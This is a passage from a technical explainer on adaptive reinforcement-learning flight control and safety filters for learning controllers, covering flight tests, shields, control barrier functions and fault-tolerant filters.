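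The controller estimates both matrices by recursive least squares, which corrects the model after every measurement. Teirlinck and van Kampen (2024), in *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning*, give the equations. They stack $F$ and $G$ into one matrix of estimates, $\Theta$, and the changes in motion and controls into one vector, $X_t$:

$$\epsilon_t = \Delta x_{t+1}^{T} - X_t^{T}\Theta_{t-1}$$

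$$\Theta_t = \Theta_{t-1} + \frac{\Lambda_{t-1}X_t}{\kappa + X_t^{T}\Lambda_{t-1}X_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

$$\Lambda_t = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left[\Lambda_{t-1} - \frac{\Lambda_{t-1}X_tX_t^{T}\Lambda_{t-1}}{\kappa + X_t^{T}\Lambda_{t-1}X_t}\right]$$

The error $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between the actual change and the one the model predicted. The matrix $\Lambda$ represents uncertainty about the estimates. It starts very large, so the first measurements change the model a lot, and it shrinks as informative data accumulate.

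The forgetting factor $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, weights a measurement $n$ steps old by $\kappa^n$. With 100 measurements a second, a factor of 0.98 gives the model a memory of about half a second. A factor of 1 weights all data equally, so measurements from the healthy aircraft slow the model's adaptation after a fault. Lowering the factor lets the model change faster but makes it more sensitive to sensor noise.

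### Why the controls have to keep moving

Recursive least squares works only if the controls vary enough to distinguish one effect from another in the data, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. This can be hard to meet because a controller's own feedback can hide the effect of the controls.

Take an invented aircraft with one measured motion, for which $F = 0.9$ and $G = 0.5$. Its controller always responds to a change in motion with $\Delta u_t = -0.4\,\Delta x_t$, so the data follow

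$$\Delta x_{t+1} = (0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.4)\,\Delta x_t = 0.7\,\Delta x_t$$

A model with $F = 0.5$ and $G = -0.5$ makes the same predictions, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4$ is also 0.7. Both models therefore fit the data equally well, even though the elevator works backwards in the second. Adding a small, independent variation to the command shows which model is right, because the two models predict opposite responses to it.

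Calm flight causes a different problem when the forgetting factor $\kappa$ is below 1. If nothing moves, $X_t$ is zero and the third equation divides $\Lambda$ by $\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 0.98$ and 100 steps a second, $\Lambda$ grows about 7.5-fold every second. A little sensor noise can then cause large errors in the model.

### From the model to a control law

The second calculation estimates the cost-to-go, which is the discounted total of all future costs. In iADP, each step's cost combines the squared tracking error with the squared control effort, using weights that the designer chooses. TensorAeroSpace, a software package that implements the method, approximates the cost-to-go as

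$$V(X_t) = X_t^{T} P X_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the controller's full state, not the changes used to fit the model. The software fits $P$ by least squares on a batch of recent data, so that the estimate at each step is close to that step's cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

Because the model is linear and the cost is quadratic, the best next command has an exact formula. For a single pitch rate with a constant target, let $e_t$ be the tracking error, $f$ and $g$ the model's two numbers, $p$ the cost-to-go weight, $r$ the weight on control effort and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Minimising the cost gives

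$$\Delta u_t = -\,\frac{\gamma p g\,(e_t + f\,\Delta e_t) + r\,u_{t-1}}{r + \gamma p g^2}$$

The controller applies this command, measures the result and repeats the cycle. It has no neural network, so engineers can inspect the numbers it learns.

If the estimate of $g$ has the wrong sign, every correction for the tracking error goes the wrong way. The correction is proportional to $g$, and the $g^2$ in the denominator is positive either way.

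For example, suppose the nose is pitching up 1 degree per second too fast, and each degree of elevator slows it by 0.5 degrees per second. Ignoring momentum and any penalty on control effort, 2 degrees of elevator removes the error. With the sign of $g$ reversed, the controller moves the elevator 2 degrees the other way, and the error doubles to 2 degrees per second. Each further correction doubles the error again until the elevator reaches its limit.

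### Test flights on a Cessna Citation

In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) report testing iADP on a Cessna Citation II research jet in November 2022 and August 2023, after checks in simulation and on the ground. In a 2024 conference paper with the same title, they describe the flights as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning control on an aircraft in the class covered by CS-25, the European certification standard for large aeroplanes.

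The controller started every trial with no model of the aircraft and kept nothing from earlier trials. It had to make the aircraft follow a changing target for pitch rate or roll rate. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the control surfaces followed a preset pattern regardless of the aircraft's motion. In the pitch trial that the researchers describe in most detail, this pattern was a "3211" manoeuvre, a series of elevator steps in alternating directions, lasting three, two, one and one units of time. The researchers also added a small sine wave to the controller's later commands to maintain excitation.

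The first ten trials separated learning from testing. In the trial with the 3211 manoeuvre, the controller fitted its model for 20 seconds and then froze it. It then trained its control law for 40 seconds and froze that too before a 40-second test. In the last eleven trials, the controller kept updating both the model and the control law throughout.

| Type of learning | Pitch trials that met the specification | Roll trials that met the specification |
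|---|---|---|
| Separate phases (first 10 trials) | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Continuous (last 11 trials) | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |

In both failed pitch trials, the model's parameters had the wrong sign, and in one the researchers also recorded reversed commands. The journal paper does not give a cause. Freezing the model would have made such an error worse by preventing later measurements from correcting it.

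In two of the three failed roll trials, the aircraft drifted away from level flight, and the researchers judged the model-learning phase too short in one of them. In the third, the response oscillated and the prediction errors were large. Konatala and colleagues describe the aircraft's sideways motion as unstable, so leaving roll without feedback for 20 seconds was riskier than doing the same in pitch.

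If the five failures had been distributed at random among the 21 trials, all five would have occurred in the first ten only about 1% of the time. The improvement was probably real, but continuous learning may not have been the only cause. The researchers also used the early trials to choose the learning signals, the length of each phase and the target motions, so they knew much more about how to run a trial by the time they switched to continuous learning.

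The success criterion was also fairly loose. The first trial passed despite an oscillating response, although the researchers' notes call the third trial the "first success". When the researchers put more weight on tracking error, the aircraft followed the target more closely but the elevator oscillated more. In one of the successful continuous trials, some of the model's prediction errors grew after about 30 seconds. The researchers think sharp control movements when feedback began caused this.

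Reaching this stage had already required work on the sensors. In simulations for an earlier thesis, *Design of Reinforcement Learning based Incremental Flight Control Laws*, Konatala found that noisy signals and sensor delays worsened the controller's performance. Filtering helped with the noise, but the delays still had to be dealt with before any flight test. The flight controller filtered its measurements before using them.

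### Changing the aircraft without breaking it

The researchers tested adaptation by changing the aircraft's configuration rather than injecting faults. They ran two trials in normal cruise configuration and one each with the landing gear down, the flaps at 15 degrees and the flaps at 40 degrees. The controller followed the roll target in all five, though it oscillated somewhat with the flaps at 40 degrees.

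The pilots made each change and steadied the aircraft before switching the controller on, and the controller then learned from scratch. The trials therefore show that the same method can learn to fly four configurations, but not that it can replace an old model with a new one after a sudden change. After a real fault, the controller would start with a model of the healthy aircraft, and there might not be 20 seconds to spare for a preset manoeuvre.

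To check whether the controller had adapted, the researchers compared the parameters it learned in the different configurations. The parameters of the control law differed more between the first cruise trial and the trial with flaps at 40 degrees than between the two cruise trials, which suggests that the controller learned a different law for the changed aircraft. Estimates of control effectiveness varied too much for a clear comparison. This is a concern because an actuator fault would change this part of the model most directly.

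The tests were narrow in other ways. In each trial, the controller handled either pitch or roll, while the control surfaces for the other stayed still. A program generated the targets, so the tests did not include a pilot steering through the controller and reacting as its behaviour changed. The controller also tracked the aircraft's rotation rate rather than its angle, so it did not directly control attitude.

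Mathematical guarantees only partly fill these gaps. Li and van Kampen (2023), in *Stability Analysis for Incremental Adaptive Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors*, proved that a related algorithm converges and analysed its stability, but tested it against actuator faults only in simulation. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* notes that guarantees for conventional adaptive control typically assume the unknown parameters stay constant or change slowly, whereas a jammed or broken control surface changes them suddenly.

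### Starting from a trained policy

A hybrid controller combines a policy trained in simulation and then frozen with a small part that keeps learning in flight, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch. Teirlinck and van Kampen built one in a simulation of the Citation, using a soft actor-critic policy like the one Dally and van Kampen had trained for the same type of aircraft. They inserted trainable layers between the frozen ones and initialised them to pass signals through unchanged, so the hybrid began with the same behaviour as the trained policy.

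The online part uses incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP), a relative of iADP with small neural networks. Its critic estimates how the expected return changes with each part of the aircraft's state, written $\lambda$. The controller adjusts its trainable parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L$, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\left[\frac{\partial r_{t+1}}{\partial x_{t+1}} + \gamma\,\lambda(s_{t+1})\right] G\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial \theta}$$

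where $r$ is the reward, $s$ is the controller's input and $a$ is its command. The matrix $G$ appears here too, so a wrong sign would make the controller learn in the wrong direction. If a fault only weakens the elevator, the old sign remains correct and learning can still move the right way, even with an outdated model.

The trained policy's normal movements also provide the excitation needed to fit the model. In a 60-second practice task, the model settled in about 8 seconds, though the aircraft strayed from its targets for roughly the first 20 seconds. Teirlinck and van Kampen then compared the hybrid with the frozen policy alone. The percentages in the table are average tracking errors relative to the target's range. For sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel, they are relative to a fixed range.

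| Condition | Frozen policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 2.77% | 2.03% |
| Elevator loses 70% of its effect | 7.99% | 2.53% |
| Ailerons lose 90% of their effect | 3.28% | 2.46% |

The hybrid helped most with the weakened elevator, where the frozen policy left a large altitude error. With weakened ailerons, the frozen policy already compensated well by moving them much further. The hybrid tracked its targets more closely in all three cases but also oscillated more.

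These results come from a controller whose online practice had already succeeded. When the researchers repeated the practice 50 times with different random starting values for the critic, only 36 runs were both stable and smooth. Smaller starting values raised this to all 50, and larger ones lowered it to 24. Teirlinck and van Kampen suggest that a controller could safely abandon a failed run and return to the frozen policy. It would have to detect the failure early enough to recover, and the frozen policy would have to be able to fly the damaged aircraft.

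A hybrid can also start with an inaccurate model. *Reinforcement Twinning for Hybrid Control of Flapping-Wing Drones* (2025) pre-trained a model with a deliberate bias and then adapted it online. In simulation, the hybrid outperformed both a purely model-based controller and one that used no model.

### Using uncertainty in training

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, a master's thesis at Delft, combined IDHP with a policy that had learned the whole range of possible returns. During training in simulation, the policy favoured actions according to

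$$Q_V(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \mu\,\sigma_Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the expected return and $\sigma_Q$ is its standard deviation. A positive $\mu$ makes the agent prefer actions with less certain outcomes. In the thesis, $\mu$ began at 1 and fell to 0 over a million training steps.

The online part of the controller adapts continuously in flight, regardless of uncertainty about returns, by rescaling and mixing the frozen policy's commands to the elevator, ailerons and rudder. If the model's prediction error passes a threshold, a separate rule resets $\Lambda$ to its large starting value so that the model can change quickly.

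The thesis compared this hybrid with one built on an ordinary soft actor-critic policy. The table gives the average tracking error for pitch, roll and sideslip together.

| Condition | Ordinary policy, frozen | Uncertainty-aware policy, frozen | Ordinary hybrid | Uncertainty-aware hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 6.30% | 8.30% | 2.18% | 2.64% |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | 8.56% | 9.73% | 6.81% | 5.99% |
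| Rudder stuck at −15° | 71.84% | 67.07% | 35.74% | 28.68% |
| Horizontal tail 30% less effective | 8.68% | 11.96% | 3.42% | 4.13% |
| Icing | 6.83% | 8.92% | 2.45% | 2.94% |

Adding online learning reduced the error in all five rows, but the uncertainty-aware policy gave the better hybrid in only two. The uncertainty-aware hybrid had its clearest advantage when the elevator lost 90% of its effect. It stayed stable and followed the pitch target part of the way, while the ordinary hybrid oscillated and tracked its targets less accurately than its frozen policy. A third hybrid, built on a risk-averse policy, lost control as it drove the surfaces to their limits. Training also penalised jerky commands by different amounts in the three policies, so their treatment of uncertainty may not explain the whole difference.

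Online learning could not restore control that the aircraft had physically lost. With the rudder stuck, the hybrids recovered much of their accuracy in pitch and roll, but the large sideslip error remained. Under icing, the aircraft gradually lost speed and height because the controller had no access to the throttle.

A reversed elevator was an especially hard test because a model that was correct before the fault then has the wrong sign. The frozen policy lost control in this test. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia tried ten reward settings for the uncertainty-aware hybrid, and only five kept control. The thesis uses one of those five, but tracking was still poor with the elevator reversed.

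The frozen policies had trained on a healthy aircraft, but the thesis chose the reward settings by comparing results across the same fault scenarios it used for testing. This weakens the evidence about unforeseen faults. A stricter test would hold back some faults until every setting was final.

### Crewed flights with faults

Flight tests in which a reinforcement learning controller learns online after an injected fault are hard to find. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Benedict and colleagues (2026) flew a very small drone with extra mass, off-centre payloads and swinging loads. Their adaptive controller kept the drone on its path better than the baselines did, but all the rotors were healthy.

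NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew crewed aircraft with a neural network that learned in flight, though not by reinforcement learning. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that flights between 2006 and 2008 compared the controller with and without the network under simulated damage and control-surface faults. For the control-surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better control of pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations involving the pilot. A pilot who reacts to an aircraft while its controller is also changing can make an oscillation worse, and the Citation trials did not include this interaction.

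The most serious precedent is the loss of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967, which killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* identifies the plane as the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. That system adjusted itself in flight but did not use reinforcement learning.

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical problem in an onboard experiment, but says that the adaptive control system contributed. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) describes what followed. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the adaptive system then set off a pitching oscillation. The oscillation grew as the air thickened, until aerodynamic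 forces broke the aircraft apart.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in simulation using a detailed model of the original controller. They also used newer theory and lessons from the accident to design a replacement controller with a mathematical proof of stability. NASA later borrowed concepts from the X-15 for an adaptive control system on its Space Launch System rocket.

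## Keeping exploration within safe limits

The controller on the Cessna Citation had to move the elevator to learn its effect. Any agent that learns on real equipment must also try actions to learn what they do, and some actions do damage. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) gives the example of a data centre, where a bad cooling policy can overheat the computers and cut off critical services. The danger is especially high early in training. A heavy penalty for overheating does not prevent the first accident, because the agent receives the penalty only after the damage.

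### Learning from simulators and logs

Training in a simulator prevents accidents during learning but does not remove the risk from faults missing from the simulator. Offline reinforcement learning also avoids exploration on the real machine, because the agent trains only on records of past operation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes DeepThermal, which learned to control combustion in thermal power stations from one to two years of plant records. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14% to 21% from an offline agent in a working data centre.

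Energy savings are weak evidence of how an agent will behave after a fault, because logs contain few faults. A fault that occurs once every ten years on average has about an 82% chance of not appearing in two years of logs. If it does appear, the logs record only how the old controller responded.

An agent may also overestimate the value of an action that seldom appears in the logs, since there is little data to correct the estimate. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes lowering the estimated value of such actions as a remedy. This keeps the agent close to past practice, which is sensible while the machine is healthy but can be harmful after a fault. If the operators never needed full cooling, the remedy lowers the estimated value of full cooling, which may now be the only action that prevents overheating.

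Engineers can also use logs to build safeguards. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) uses records of single steps to learn to predict how actions change a safety-related measurement, and corrects actions that would push the measurement past its limit. Such a predictor is unreliable in conditions that the records do not cover. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the same weakness in safety filters trained inside a learned simulator, which have blind spots wherever the simulator is wrong. It adjusts the filter according to the simulator's recent errors, and tests this method on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm.

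### Shields

Protection can also work at run time, by checking each action just before the machine carries it out. A shield does this using a formal specification, usually for a system with discrete states. The designer lists the bad states, and a program removes them. The program then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action might lead to a removed state, until there are none left to remove. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states. The action mask in the bearing experiment blocked idleness without checking where the other actions led.

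If the specification for the pump in the first section is that it must never seize, the shield allows only replacement once the pump is worn, because a worn pump can seize at full or reduced speed. The shield allows a sound pump to run at full speed, because the worst that can happen that week is wear, and the pump can still be replaced afterwards.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) write in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield of this kind prevents every policy from reaching a bad state and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. But it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of eventual failure, which may be most actions in a machine that wears unpredictably.

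The designer can instead set an acceptable probability of failure. A common method compares each action with the safest one available and blocks actions that raise the risk too much. Heck and colleagues point out that the permitted risks can add up. In one of their examples, the last of three steps carries an unavoidable 10% risk, and at each of the first two the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. Taking one risky action brings the total risk to 19%, which is within a limit of 20%, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. A shield that checks each step separately does not account for whether the agent has already taken a risk.

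Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the system left or right. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that causes certain failure. A policy that chooses failure on only one side is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always fails. When the coin lands left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. To guarantee the limit, it must therefore block failure on at least one side, which interferes with a policy that would have failed only there.

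A designer can build a shield by assuming the worst about the branches the shield does not observe. This guarantees that the limit holds, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. A shield built on optimistic assumptions blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions and gives no such guarantee. Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield up gradually. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices from logs or earlier episodes, with the worst total risk recalculated each time. The shield must stay fixed during an episode, because updating it at every step could let unsafe policies through. These guarantees hold only within the model the designer assumed.

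### Control barrier functions

Temperature, speed and height vary continuously, so control engineers usually describe safety with a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For a machine that obeys $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition on the control $u$ as

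$$\nabla h(x)\,\bigl[f(x) + g(x)\,u\bigr] \ge -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ describes how the state changes without control, and $g$ describes the effect of the control. The left side is the rate at which the margin $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. The machine may therefore approach the edge of the safe region quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and may not cross. If a control that meets this condition exists at every point in the safe region, $h$ is a control barrier function. The filter usually picks the permitted control closest to the one the agent proposed.

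A cooling plant with invented numbers will serve as an illustration. Its temperature has a limit of 100 and changes at each step by

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 6 - b\,u_t, \qquad 0 \le u_t \le 5$$

The equipment adds 6 degrees per step, and each unit of cooling $u$ removes $b$ degrees. A healthy plant has $b = 2$. The margin is $100 - T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and the filter lets the temperature rise by at most 20% of the margin in one step.

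An agent rewarded only for saving energy proposes no cooling at all, so the filter applies the least cooling that satisfies the rule:

$$u = \frac{6 - 0.2\,(100 - T)}{2}$$

At 90 degrees the margin is 10, the allowed rise is 2, and the filter applies 2 units. The temperature then rises to 92.0, 93.6, 94.9, 95.9 and 96.7, approaching 100 without reaching it.

### Keeping a backup plan ready

A positive margin does not guarantee that a safe action exists. An aircraft can be above its minimum height and still be diving too steeply to pull out. A predictive filter deals with this by keeping a backup plan, such as a level turn or an emergency stop. At every step it does the following:

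1. It predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup plan from that state for a fixed period.
3. It allows the action if the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a condition that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely.
4. Otherwise it carries out the backup plan, which passed this check at the previous step.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flying a smoother version on a modified F-16 fighter. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

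$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The number $h_I$ is the smallest margin along the simulated backup manoeuvre, and $\beta$ sets how early the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When $h_I$ reaches zero, the backup takes over completely. The mixing also avoids the heavy computation needed to find how the margin changes with each part of the aircraft's state.

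In September 2024 the team completed 14 test points over five flights, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. The filter also kept the commanded load factor, the g-force on the pilot, between 0.2 and 4 g. Its simplified model predicted that the aircraft would follow the command without overshooting, but the real controls lagged and the load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. The aircraft was healthy and the filter supervised a person, so these flights did not test protection after a fault or during learning.

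A better backup plan gives the agent more freedom, because the filter can allow any state from which the plan succeeds. Simple hand-designed plans often succeed from only a small part of the recoverable region. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) instead train the backup policy to reach a small, certified safe region as quickly as possible. The learned backup doesn't need to be certified, because the filter simulates it again at each step and relies on it only if the simulation ends safely. A second policy then learns the task with the filter in place.

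The method kept every run safe and outperformed all the baselines on a simulated drone with ten state variables, a size at which finding a safe region explicitly becomes very hard. But the proof assumes that the simulation matches the machine exactly, with known dynamics and no randomness.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches to the trusted controller when an action may be unsafe, and back once the system is safe and stable. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, and they must design a switching rule for each system. Automatic ground-collision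 avoidance on military jets works similarly. When it predicts an impact, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting an unverified learned controller operate the system only while the conditions that make it safe to use still hold, because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

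In the cooling plant, a switching rule could apply full cooling whenever the temperature is above 94. Otherwise the agent may take any action, since one step without cooling adds only 6 degrees. If the agent never cooled, the temperature of a healthy plant would swing between 92 and 100, and the swings themselves might wear out the equipment.

Switching confines the learned controller to the region from which the trusted controller can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region by switching among several trusted controllers and recalculating the safe region as conditions change. Their design for mobile robots stayed safe when they injected faults.

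Engineers normally design the trusted controller by conventional methods, but an agent can also learn it. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) trains an emergency controller alongside a regular one. The emergency controller learns to maximise the chance of staying in the safe region assuming the regular controller takes the worst possible actions, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions. But the agent has to learn from experience which actions lead out of the safe region, so early training would still be risky on real equipment.

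### Learning the best policy under a filter

Researchers have often assumed that a filter prevents the agent from learning the best policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter $\phi$, which satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe in state } s, \qquad \phi(s,a) = \text{some safe action otherwise}$$

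An action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. This is stricter than the requirement in a constrained MDP, which limits only the average amount of harm.

The theorem holds because the filter replaces every unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged. The agent can therefore still carry out any safe policy, and whatever it learns is safe once filtered, so the best filtered policy achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges here, because the agent can treat the filter as part of the machine.

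The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the safe region and that the machine's behaviour never changes. A perfect filter is hard to obtain because the exact calculation does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. For tests with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate which states were safe and to act as the backup. When the filter relied on the estimate alone, the car still broke its limits, though less often than with unfiltered methods. When the filter simulated the backup plan at each step, the car stayed within its limits in all five training runs on both tasks. It also earned at least as much reward as with the unfiltered methods. A safe backup was easy to find because a car is safe once it stops, whereas an aircraft cannot safely stop in flight.

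The learned policy needs the filter permanently, because the filter replaces unsafe actions before they have any effect, and so nothing in training discourages the policy from proposing them. The agent in the cooling plant can always propose zero cooling and still use as little energy as the filter permits, so the plant's safety depends entirely on the filter.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building a shield from data when the machine's behaviour is unknown. The method aims to find a region in which the machine can remain for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It needs a safe region to start from and a known set of features that captures how the machine behaves. The risk also accumulates, so a machine with a 1% chance of leaving the region in each period has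 only about a 60% chance of staying inside for 50 periods.

The proof covers a region fixed in advance and uses separate data for each stage of the calculation. An agent that keeps enlarging its safe region would normally reuse its data, and Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that extending the guarantee to this case requires a further argument.

### When the filter's model is out of date

Oh and colleagues note that engineers can reuse a filter for new tasks as long as the machine's behaviour and the definition of failure stay the same, but a fault changes that behaviour. If the cooling plant loses a quarter of its cooling power, $b$ falls to 1.5, but the filter still uses $b = 2$. At 90 degrees, the filter applies 2 units of cooling and predicts 92.0, but the temperature rises to 93.0. It then rises to 95.6, 97.7, 99.6 and 101.1, breaking the limit on the fifth step.

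The plant had enough cooling the whole time. At full power, the damaged cooler removes 7.5 degrees per step while the equipment adds 6, so even at 99.6 degrees the cooler could have brought the temperature down to 98.1 in one step. The filter never applied more than 3 units in those five steps because its model predicted this would be enough. If nothing else changed, the temperature would level off at about 110, with the filter applying 4 of the 5 available units.

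The table compares this filter with four alternatives, in each case with an agent that proposes no cooling. Temperatures start at 90.

| Protection | Next five temperatures after the fault | Healthy plant in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% rule, assuming $b = 2$ | 93.0, 95.6, 97.7, 99.6, 101.1 | Approaches 100 |
| Any action with a predicted result of at most 100, assuming $b = 2$ | 96.0, 100.5, 101.6, 101.9, 102.0 | Stays at 100 |
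| Full cooling above 94 | 96.0, 94.5, 93.0, 99.0, 97.5 | Swings between 92 and 100 |
| 20% rule, assuming $b = 1.5$ | 92.0, 93.6, 94.9, 95.9, 96.7 | Settles at 92.5 |
| 20% rule, estimating $b$ after each step | 93.0, 94.4, 95.5, 96.4, 97.1 | Approaches 100 |

The filter in the second row is perfect for a healthy plant, but here it breaks the limit after only two steps. Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive filter available. That is right when the model is correct, but a permissive filter lets the agent use up the margin that would have absorbed an error in the model.

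The switching rule in the third row keeps the temperature within the limit because it never uses $b$ to decide how much cooling to apply. It only requires that full cooling can stop the temperature from rising, which is true whenever $b$ is at least 1.2.

Daş and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated drone that was about 59% heavier than its filter's model. Each unit of thrust accelerated the drone 37% less than the filter predicted, so the filter intervened too late and the drone dropped below its minimum height. If the filter's model predicted the opposite of a control's true effect, as the learned model did in some of the Citation trials, the filter's corrections would push the machine towards the limit.

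### Allowing for a weaker machine

The simplest response is to design the filter for a damaged machine. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) shows how to shrink the safe region when the machine's unknown properties lie within a known range. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) considers errors in the control. With a suitable margin, the machine stays inside the original safe region when these errors are small. Larger errors can push it past the limit, but it stays inside an enlarged region. For the cooling plant with the wrong model, the enlarged region ends at 110.

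The drawback of assuming $b = 1.5$ is that the filter applies more cooling than a healthy plant needs, so the temperature settles at 92.5 and the top of the permitted range goes unused. To cover every fault the plant could survive, the filter would have to assume $b = 1.2$. A healthy plant would then settle at 88, which is colder than it was at the start.

### Estimating the fault inside the filter

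The first step after the fault already contains a warning, since the filter predicted 92.0 and the sensor showed 93.0. With 2 units of cooling, the observed change implies

$$b = \frac{90 + 6 - 93}{2} = 1.5$$

In the last row of the table, the filter makes this calculation after every step and uses the new value from then on.

One reading is seldom enough on a real machine. The temperature would also have reached 93.0 if the cooler were healthy and the equipment had begun to add 7 degrees per step. A sensor error of up to half a degree could put the estimate of $b$ anywhere between 1.25 and 1.75. If the filter applied no cooling, the reading would contain no information about the cooler.

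The estimate can also arrive too late. If a fault occurs when the plant is at 99.5 degrees, the temperature reaches 101.1 at the next step, before the filter has any evidence of the fault. To keep that first step within the limit, the plant would have to stay below about 98.2 degrees while healthy. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that methods that separate estimation from safety can break limits while the estimate is still settling.

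The filter by Daş and colleagues combines an estimate with a margin. It starts with a known range for each uncertain property of the machine. As data come in, it updates its estimates and calculates how wrong each could still be. It then simulates the backup plan with the current estimates and tightens the limits by the largest effect the remaining errors could have. The margins are therefore wide at first and shrink as the estimates improve. If the machine's movements give little information about these properties, the margins stay wide, so safety does not depend on the persistent excitation that the Citation controller needed. In simulation, the filter kept the heavy drone within its limits.

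The proof assumes that the unknown properties are constant, and the error bound in Daş and colleagues' estimator never grows. If a filter using such an estimator had already settled on $b = 2$ when the cooler failed, its bound would be wrong and it would under-cool like the filter in the first row of the table. A designer could widen the range again whenever a prediction misses badly, but the filter would still need at least one bad prediction first, so it would also need a standing reserve.

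Adaptive barriers build the changing estimate into the barrier function. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) introduced a version that keeps the machine from moving any closer to the edge of the safe region. In the cooling plant, this rule would forbid any rise above 90. The 2020 method of shrinking the safe region relaxed this requirement. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* goes further by letting the safety margin influence how the estimate changes, and proves that the machine stays safe as long as its properties lie within a known bound. Its tests simulated a car's cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone passing through a narrow gate. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) gives conditions for systems that change in steps, as the cooling plant does, and allows for outside disturbances.

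### False interventions

A wrong model can also make the filter act when there is no danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports a case where the filter's model predicted that a safety score would drop sharply to about 0.5, but the score of the real next state stayed close to 1. The paper instead uses a neural network to score the state and action together, without using the model to predict the next state. This network did better than the model-based version when conditions changed, but its scores are estimates and can also be wrong.

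Unnecessary interventions can do harm. If the agent keeps proposing an action that the filter rejects, the machine may oscillate or stop altogether, as when a robot keeps trying to drive through an obstacle instead of going round it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists this kind of deadlock among the open problems for barrier methods.

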